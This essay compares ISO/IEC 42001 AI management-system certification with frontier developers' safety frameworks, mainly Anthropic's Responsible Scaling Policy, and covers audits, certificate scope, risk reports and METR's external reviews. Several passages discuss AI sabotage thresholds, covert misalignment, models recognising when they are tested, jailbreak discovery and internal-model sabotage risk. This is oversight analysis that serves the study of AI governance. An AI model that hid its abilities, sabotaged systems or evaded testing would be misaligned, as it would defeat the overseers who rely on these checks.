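# Third-party certification and company self-governance as instruments for frontier AI safety

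## Certifiable standards and company safety frameworks

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small group of companies develops them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Two private instruments partly govern how these companies handle the dangers of their models. The first is certification, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's practices meet a published standard and, if they do, issues a certificate. The second is the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. Both began as voluntary, though some laws now require large developers to publish a framework.

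Each instrument yields attestations, which are statements by a named party that something meets specified requirements. Any comparison has to establish who makes each statement and what it is about. It also has to cover the reassessment trigger (the date, event or measurement that requires a new assessment), escalation (how a finding reaches people with authority to act on it) and the halt (a stop to training, internal use or release). Losing a certificate does not in itself bring about a halt, because the company may go on training and selling models without one.

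### The standard: ISO/IEC 42001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards that national bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and ANSI in the United States, negotiate in committee. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, has worked on AI since 2018. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system.

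A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to direct some part of its work. A management-system standard is a published set of requirements for such a system, against which an auditor can check the organisation. A product standard for bicycle helmets specifies the impact a helmet must absorb, whereas a management-system standard specifies how the manufacturer sets its test limits, records failures and corrects them.

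Since 2012, ISO has prescribed a common structure for management-system standards, with the same clause sequence, core text and definitions. ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security both follow it, so a company that already holds an information-security certificate can extend its existing system to AI rather than build a second one. The structure also reflects the plan-do-check-act cycle, an older idea from quality management in which an organization plans what to do, does it, checks the results, makes corrections and starts again.

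The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, after three preliminary clauses. Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to identify which circumstances and whose expectations affect its AI work, and to set the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements on risk. The organisation must set its own risk criteria, assess its risks against them, choose how to treat those risks, and define a process for assessing how its systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. Clause 7, on support, covers money, staff, competence, communication and documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans and to repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Clause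 9 requires it to measure its performance, audit itself and report the results to management. Clause 10, on improvement, requires it to react to failures, look for their cause and correct it. Clauses 4 to 7 correspond to the "plan" stage of the plan-do-check-act cycle, clause 8 to "do", clause 9 to "check" and clause 10 to "act".

Annex A supplements the clauses with a reference list of controls, which are specific measures for managing a risk. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives, divided as follows.

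| Group in Annex A | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, its review |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; a way for staff to report concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing and people |
| Assessing impacts of AI systems | 4 | A process for judging effects on people and society, and its records |
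| AI system life cycle | 9 | Design, testing, deployment, monitoring, logs |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, outside reports of harm, notice of incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Responsible and intended use |
| Third-party and customer relationships | 3 | Division of duties with suppliers and customers |

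An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It must compare the measures it has chosen with the list and justify any omissions in a document called the statement of applicability. Three further annexes give guidance on applying the controls, list objectives and risk sources such as model drift (changes in a model's performance as the world departs from its training data), and discuss use in particular sectors. None of the controls specifies a dangerous ability, such as help with weapons, or a test result that would require a company to act.

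A certification body is the firm that audits an organisation against the standard and issues the certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a national or other authorised body, that the certification body is competent and impartial. A certificate's scope is the part of the organisation, and the activities and systems, that it covers. A company may choose a narrow scope. A nonconformity is a finding that the organisation does not meet a requirement, and a major one prevents certification or puts the certificate at risk. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with shorter annual surveillance audits between full certification audits.

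### Safety frameworks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or another stated response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four. The least demanding covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a novel weapon. Another covers AI systems with enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. The last covers AI that automates research, especially AI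 research.

A safeguard is a measure that makes it less likely that a dangerous ability leads to harm. For the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving on its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen what users type and what the main model answers; access rules for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from the classifiers; red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the protections; rewards for outsiders who find a way around them; and security controls. Together, the threshold and safeguards form a conditional promise that the developer will have specific protections in place if a model has a specific ability.

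Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, borrowing the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

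At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. The companies promised to publish, before the next summit in France in February 2025, safety frameworks that defined the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. The commitments had no legal force. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, shortly before the summit.

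Each framework has named dangers, thresholds, tests, safeguards and an internal decision procedure, but the details differ. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and the third version of its framework, from September 2025, added one for harmful manipulation. Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta's staff describe the scenarios that could lead to each outcome, then ask whether a model would uniquely enable one of them. A model that helps an attacker no more than the tools already available would therefore not reach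 Meta's highest level, however capable it is.

Anthropic has revised its framework most often, and secondary accounts have confused the order of the versions. At least one aggregator report of October 2026 presented version 2.2 as new. Anthropic's list of versions dates it to 14 May 2025 and describes it as a minor revision that amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026, and still called the policy a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest known version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, still linked to it as the company's policy on 12 November.

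The rewritten document separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. It cites a collective-action problem: if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

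Anthropic's framework relies heavily on two new documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for the company's safety work, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why it judges that risk acceptable. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, with redactions.

### Who sets the limit, and who can move it

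Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation decides how much risk to accept. According to Dhiman, the standard governs processes, and the definition of high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, a contract or, in the European Union, law. Two developers could therefore both hold valid certificates even if one released a model that the other would withhold, as long as each had written down its criteria, applied them and kept the records. The standard does not require either developer to publish its criteria.

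A safety framework defines danger more specifically than a certifiable standard does. Anthropic's policy specifies that help with biological weapons counts, roughly how much help, to whom, and which protections follow. The framework is closer to the standard on how much risk may remain, because it sets no numerical limit and gives no outsider a vote. Under version 3.4, each risk report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the report also needs approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who elect some of the directors. Unlike the standard,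 the framework requires the company to give its reasons in public.

Earlier editions of Anthropic's safety framework defined safety levels by specific required controls. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may therefore be very different from another's. The change also makes the framework harder to audit, because an auditor can check whether a control exists far more easily than whether an argument is strong.

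The two texts also change differently. National standards bodies revise ISO/IEC 42001 by committee and vote, and a certified company cannot remove a requirement on its own. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to its framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the changes. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

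Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how this freedom works in practice. Anthropic introduced it in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Version 3.4 sets out two ways to meet it. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has observed without it. In the second case, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

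In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Version 3.0 was unclear about which doubling the threshold meant, and in April 2026 Anthropic amended the text to rule out the productivity reading.

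In July it amended the definition again. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was constant or slowing. This appeared to narrow the threshold shortly before the company came close to it, and such changes make outsiders distrust rules that a company writes for itself. Zinner reports, however, that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, which counts against that suspicion, at least in this case. Anthropic based the statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the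 second route concerns a trend across models and allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. But the company wrote, revised and applied the definition itself, and outsiders could not see enough of its forecasts to test the result.

Other amendments have strengthened oversight in some respects and loosened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company reduced the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, saying that some material had become too sensitive to circulate so widely.

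### First-party, second-party and third-party checks

Standards bodies classify checks by the relation between the checker and what is checked. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. The internal audit in clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 is a first-party check, as is much of what companies do under their safety frameworks. When Anthropic replaced its original policy in October 2024, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of the old one. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The disclosure was candid, and few outsiders could have discovered the missing techniques, but the same company identified the lapses, assessed their risk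 and relaxed the testing deadline.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself a roadmap goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on the company's own comparison of its automated system with the outsiders' results.

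A second-party check is done by someone with an interest in using the product, typically a customer. For example, a bank might inspect a developer's security before buying access to a model. The bank has a motive to be thorough and can buy from another developer, but it will look for what matters to it, which may not include dangers to the general public.

Third-party checks come from a body that neither supplies the product nor has a user's interest in it. Certification bodies are the standard example, even though the company under examination normally pays them. An external assessor, an outside organisation that examines a developer's models, safeguards or claims without issuing a certificate, can also be a third party. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acted as an external assessor when it reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. For formal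 reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic bars any organisation with a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

A third party reviewing a company's risk report comments on the company's reasoning and on the overall level of risk. A compliance review is narrower, with an outsider checking whether the company has followed its own safety framework. Anthropic undertakes to commission a compliance review about once a year, limited to its policy's main procedural commitments and "not substantive outcomes". This is similar in kind to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, except that the company under review wrote the requirements.

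## What a management-system certificate attests

By issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certification body states that a company's AI management system, within a stated scope, meets the standard. How much an outsider can infer from the certificate depends on the certification procedure, which is governed by two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every body that certifies management systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board gives to applicants, lists the requirements of both clause by clause.

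### From scope to certificate

The company first decides what the certificate should cover. In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Manimbo and Sigman (2026) describe this process at Schellman, the American certification body where both work. The company starts by determining whether it is a user, provider or developer of AI, because its role affects how far each control applies to it. For example, a provider that buys its model from another firm shares some of the life-cycle controls with that firm. The company then names the AI systems and components in scope and the function they support, and records its choice of controls, with reasons, in the statement of applicability.

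A company can have several management systems, each with its own scope. Oracle obtained certification from Schellman for separate systems covering its cloud AI, health and life-sciences services.

The certification body can reject the scope a company proposes. ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the company's risk assessment extends to the edge of the scope. If a service in scope depends on something outside it, such as a shared computing facility, the risk assessment must cover the connection. The audit report must also include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate.

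These rules still allow large omissions because they all start from the AI systems that the company has named. A developer could name its chat product and the interface through which customers' software uses its models, but leave out an unreleased model that its own engineers use to write code, because that is a different system. Training is harder to exclude for a company that certifies its own models in the role of developer, since training is plainly a significant process for it. But a company that sought certification only as a provider could argue that its training team was a supplier. The auditors would then look mainly at how the two divided responsibilities, and much less at the training itself. These gaps are serious for frontier AI because a model with wide access to a company's systems could sabotage them, or an intruder could steal the model, well before any customer uses it.

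After the company and the certification body sign a legally enforceable agreement, the certification body works out how many days the audit needs and chooses a team. The company agrees the dates in advance, learns the auditors' names and may object to any auditor.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study documents to see whether the company has designed a management system that could meet the standard and whether the company is ready for the full audit. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, says this usually takes one or two days. The auditors point out anything that could later become a nonconformity, which the company can fix before stage 2. The auditors may also postpone or cancel stage 2.

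In stage 2, the auditors examine the company's practice by interviewing staff, watching processes and reading records. Sigman says this usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the size of the scope. Manimbo and Sigman expect the company to have first assessed how its systems could affect people, and then to show the auditors a register in which it logs and tracks the risks. ISO/IEC 42006 also gives stage 2 the aim of confirming that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. A company can therefore fail for ignoring a rule it wrote itself, even if the standard does not contain that rule.

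Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and to the evidence for it. They may not suggest its cause or a solution, because they would then be checking their own advice at the next audit. The company has to find the cause and propose a correction. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. The certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before granting a certificate. If the body cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the body only has to accept the company's plan to correct it. A newly certified company may therefore still have known faults that it has promised to correct.

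The auditors only recommend. Other people at the certification body review the file and decide whether to grant the certificate.

### Who checks the certification body

Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. The main ones for ISO/IEC 42001 include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. An accreditation body reviews a certification body's procedures, audit methods and staff competence, and its assessors watch the auditors conduct a real audit. Sigman writes that accreditation bodies repeat this process every year.

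Schellman (2024) announced in September 2024 that it was the first certification body to hold ANAB's accreditation for the AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2026) added ANAB's accreditation in March 2026 to those it already held from UKAS and RvA, and described itself as the first to hold all three. Bodies without accreditation can also issue certificates, but then nobody has checked the certifier. Sigman complains that one organisation claimed to have the first certificate before the standard's final text was published.

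Many of the rules protect the auditors' independence. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called, or outsource the certification audits to another firm. It needs insurance or an equivalent arrangement in proportion to its clients' turnover, though ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that this is not product liability cover. The company under audit pays the fee, which creates a conflict of interest that the rules reduce but do not remove.

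The rules also require an AI auditor to have a university-level education or its equivalent, four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. Auditors must also have worked on earlier management-system audits. The team leader should have learned from someone who has done at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after publication, experience of information-security audits can count instead.

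These qualifications are reasonable for judging whether a company manages its AI in an orderly way, but they provide little basis for judging whether a test of a model's ability to design a pathogen was sound. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the team to understand the risks of the client's sector. A certification body could read that as a reason to bring in a biosecurity specialist as a technical expert, though the minimum qualifications do not require this.

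ANAB vouches for Schellman's competence, and Schellman vouches for a client's management system, but no one in this chain vouches for the client's models.

### What an outsider can infer

A certificate must identify the company, the edition of the standard, the scope, the dates of validity and the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to identify the version of the statement of applicability used for the certification, and to state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. The company may not put the certification mark on a product, or suggest that the certificate covers a product or any activity outside the scope.

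A management-system certificate means that auditors examined a sample of evidence and concluded that the company, within the certified scope, ran a management system that met the standard's requirements. Those include having a working process for finding, assessing and treating AI risks. The certificate does not mean that the remaining risk is low, that a particular model is safe, or that the company obeys the law. The auditors consider whether the management system can keep the company within its legal obligations, but under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

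Certification bodies sometimes state the limits themselves. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's quality-management system, issued under the same general rules, says that because such assessments rest on samples, it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified".

Auditors who check only a sample can miss lapses. If a company changed its AI systems 200 times in a year and skipped the required risk assessment for 10 of those changes, an auditor who picked 10 of the 200 at random would have about a 59 per cent chance of missing every lapse. If the company skipped only one assessment, the chance of missing it would be 95 per cent. Auditors do not have to sample at random, and ISO/IEC 42006 refers to selecting evidence according to risk, so a competent team would probably start with the release of the most capable model. That works if the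 auditors know which model it is and the company has included it in the scope. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to tell the company at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty, and to repeat this in their report.

The public does not normally see that report. The certification body gives it to the client, and must keep what it learned during the audit confidential unless the client has already published it. It can generally disclose this information to others only if the client consents in writing or the law requires it. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* adds that the firm does not make complaints about its clients public unless a court requires it.

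The client may also withhold information from the auditors. Before the audit, the certification body asks what the client cannot show them, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work, and decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If not, the audit has to wait until the two agree on access. Going ahead without the material may often be sensible, since an auditor can check that a company reviews its code without reading the code. But the certificate does not have to say what the client withheld, so an outsider cannot tell what the auditors agreed to do without.

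### Anthropic's certificate of January 2025

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had achieved accredited certification, and called itself one of the first frontier AI laboratories to do so. Schellman issued the certificate under its ANAB accreditation, which was then less than four months old. ISO/IEC 42006 was published later that year, so its published rules on the competence of AI auditors did not apply to the audit, regardless of what ANAB required of Schellman at the time.

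Anthropic described the certificate as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The elements it listed included policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended, information for users, and defined responsibilities. This is a fair account of what ISO/IEC 42001 covers, but "comprehensive" is Anthropic's own word, and an auditor's finding of conformity applies only within the certificate's scope.

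The announcement does not state the certification's scope. It refers to "our AI management system" and names no products, models or stages of development. It mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, among the existing work on which the certification "builds", but does not specify whether Schellman treated the framework's thresholds and promised safeguards as part of the system it audited.

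Two other public pages give little information about the certificate's scope. On a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials and sends users of its consumer products to a different page. This may mean that the certificate covers only the commercial products, but Anthropic would list it on a page for business customers even if it covered consumer products too. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry body's public register dated 21 October 2025, describes the standard in general terms and gives no scope.

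Readers can consult the certificate itself, which Anthropic said it had put in its online Trust Center. Anthropic's help page tells readers to request copies of compliance documents there. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires a certification body to tell anyone who asks what a client's scope is and whether its certificate is valid, although the client can ask it to restrict this information in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Schellman's *Certificate Directory* lets anyone search for certified clients by name, certificate number or standard.

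A determined outsider can therefore find out who issued Anthropic's certificate, whether it is valid and, usually, how its scope is worded. The scope wording is the best available evidence of whether the certificate covers training and internal use. The certificate will not show which controls Anthropic left out, because it gives only the version of the statement of applicability, not its contents. Nor will it show how many nonconformities the auditors found or how much risk Anthropic had decided to accept. The level of accepted risk matters most for judging how the company would handle a dangerous model.

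### Other frontier developers

CEPA, a Washington think tank, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Meta and xAI are not on the list, but they may still hold certificates.

Google Cloud announced its accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 18 December 2024, slightly before Anthropic (Manfra, 2024), and its *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists the certified products. *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, in the trade publication Enterprise AI World, lists Microsoft's certified products. IBM's certificate covers its open-source models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. OpenAI describes its own coverage in one sentence on its general *Security & privacy* page.

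| Company | What its certificate or management system covers, as described in public |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system"; listed among credentials for commercial products |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and AI provider |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including the OpenAI models offered through Azure, and Security Copilot |
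| IBM | The management system for its Granite language models |

OpenAI's description is the broadest. It includes models as well as products, and "producer" is the standard's term for an organisation that develops AI, so the description seems to cover training. It is less clear whether "products and models" includes a model that only OpenAI's staff use. The page has a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified" but no certification body's name, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the certificate is accredited.

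OpenAI is more exact about security and privacy. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of its enterprise services fall under each of three audit programmes: two ISO standards, one on information security and one on privacy, and SOC 2, an accountants' examination of a service company's controls. The AI standard is not among the three. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also lists several security and privacy certificates but not the AI one.

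Microsoft's certificate shows why the role matters. A bank that uses an OpenAI model through Azure can take the certificate as evidence of how Microsoft manages the service, but how OpenAI trained the model falls under OpenAI's own management system. A similar question arises within Google, because Google DeepMind trains the Gemini models behind the listed products, and the list does not show whether that training is in scope.

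### A certified company trains a dangerous model

Even an accredited certificate whose scope includes model training has limits. Suppose a developer holds one, and its testers find that a newly trained model can guide someone with a science degree through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen, which none of its earlier models could do.

A new model is a significant change, so under clause 8 the company repeats its risk assessment. Its staff rate the possible harm as very severe but unlikely, because few people would try and the company will filter the model's answers. That combination is acceptable under the criteria the company set for itself under clause 6. The staff write an assessment of the effects on society that mentions the possible deaths. They record the tests, assign someone to monitor misuse, and take the matter to top management. Management signs, and the company releases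 the model.

At the next audit, the auditors find a risk register entry, a written impact assessment, a set of filters and the right signatures. With these in place, the company could still satisfy every requirement of clauses 4 to 10. The dangerous ability is not in itself a nonconformity, because no clause prohibits it and auditors must tie each finding to a requirement.

The company would have failed the audit if it had skipped the assessment, or if management had released the model when the company's own AI policy prohibited it. Auditors following ISO/IEC 42006 also ensure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, so they should record a finding if the company rated a risk as severe and did nothing about it. An auditor could object to the low estimate of likelihood if the staff had invented it without following the company's method, but would have little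 to cite if they had followed the method and judged badly.

If the certificate covered only released products, even these checks might come too late, because the auditors might have no reason to look at the model while the company was using it internally.

Defenders of the standard can reply that this criticism mistakes the certificate's purpose, which is discipline in how a company runs its AI work. In a badly run company, the testers' finding might stay in one team's notes until after the release, with nobody clearly responsible for it. The standard requires the company to assess the risk, assign responsibility for it and keep records, which someone investigating an accident could later request. ISO/IEC 42006 also prepares auditors for that situation, since it requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the management system.

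The lack of fixed limits also has a purpose. Manimbo and Sigman report that law firms, advertising agencies and makers of medical devices have adopted the standard alongside frontier developers. A limit on AI help with pathogens would be useless to most of them, and a committee would struggle to keep it up to date for the rest. Certification is still useful to corporate customers. CEPA describes it as evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI, and Sigman notes that Microsoft requires it from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI.

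This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the certificate is worthless, but it is harder to reconcile with how the industry markets certification. BSI, for example, presents accredited certification as a way for companies to show that they handle AI ethically, openly and under sound governance. The audit can support the governance claim, but the auditors in the example were not required to test whether releasing the model was ethical.

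## Outside review of a company's own safety claims

A company's claims under its safety framework are about the AI itself, for example that a model is unlikely to sabotage the company's work. External assessors test the company's evidence and reasoning for such claims and give their conclusions in a written opinion.

### How a company makes its case

A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, describing the tests its staff ran and the results. Anthropic has also used these cards to report how much faster its AI is improving than before. It reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

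A risk report makes a longer argument and can cover several models at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, among others. Its section on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) consists of numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

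Anthropic gives four reasons for its judgement of "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on how independent they are. As an invented example, suppose someone starts with even odds that a model has a hidden fault, and each reason cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Four independent reasons would bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 per cent. If all four relied on the same tests, and the tests could not detect the fault, they might be worth no more than one reason, which would leave odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. An assessor who can see how Anthropic ran the tests can look for that kind of overlap.

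Anthropic also included a list of limitations and its own model Claude's review of the argument. One limitation is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Because the report is public, anyone can criticise it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, objected that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its main threats and had several times conceded a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. Readers can find faults like these in the text, but only the company can give them the access they need to check the data behind it.

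### METR's earlier reviews

The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments since 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the review.

METR had more objections to Anthropic's next report. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated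 answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on AI that fully automates research. AI could speed up research substantially long before that, and the speed-up could itself add to the danger.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

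Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original text and one that anticipated the changes. METR advised readers to use the review of the original. This was sensible, because a company that corrects its report after criticism could otherwise give the impression that the first version was sound.

### The review of 5 November 2026

By August 2026, the partial speed-up that METR had raised in May had become the main issue. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers such a speed-up, because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet it. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company invited METR to examine this claim.

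METR's staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them a private version of the risk report, data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with its researchers. METR published two documents on 5 November, one assessing how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating and the other reviewing the relevant section of the risk report.

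The main measurement came from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

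METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and was confident that it was not faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez said that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, though it stressed that this number was very uncertain.

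Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the staff had put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. This is consistent with what METR had written about the February survey.

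In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

A company may be fairly safe for now and still owe the stronger protections, because the threshold is meant to come before the danger. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development. Human researchers still directed the work, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

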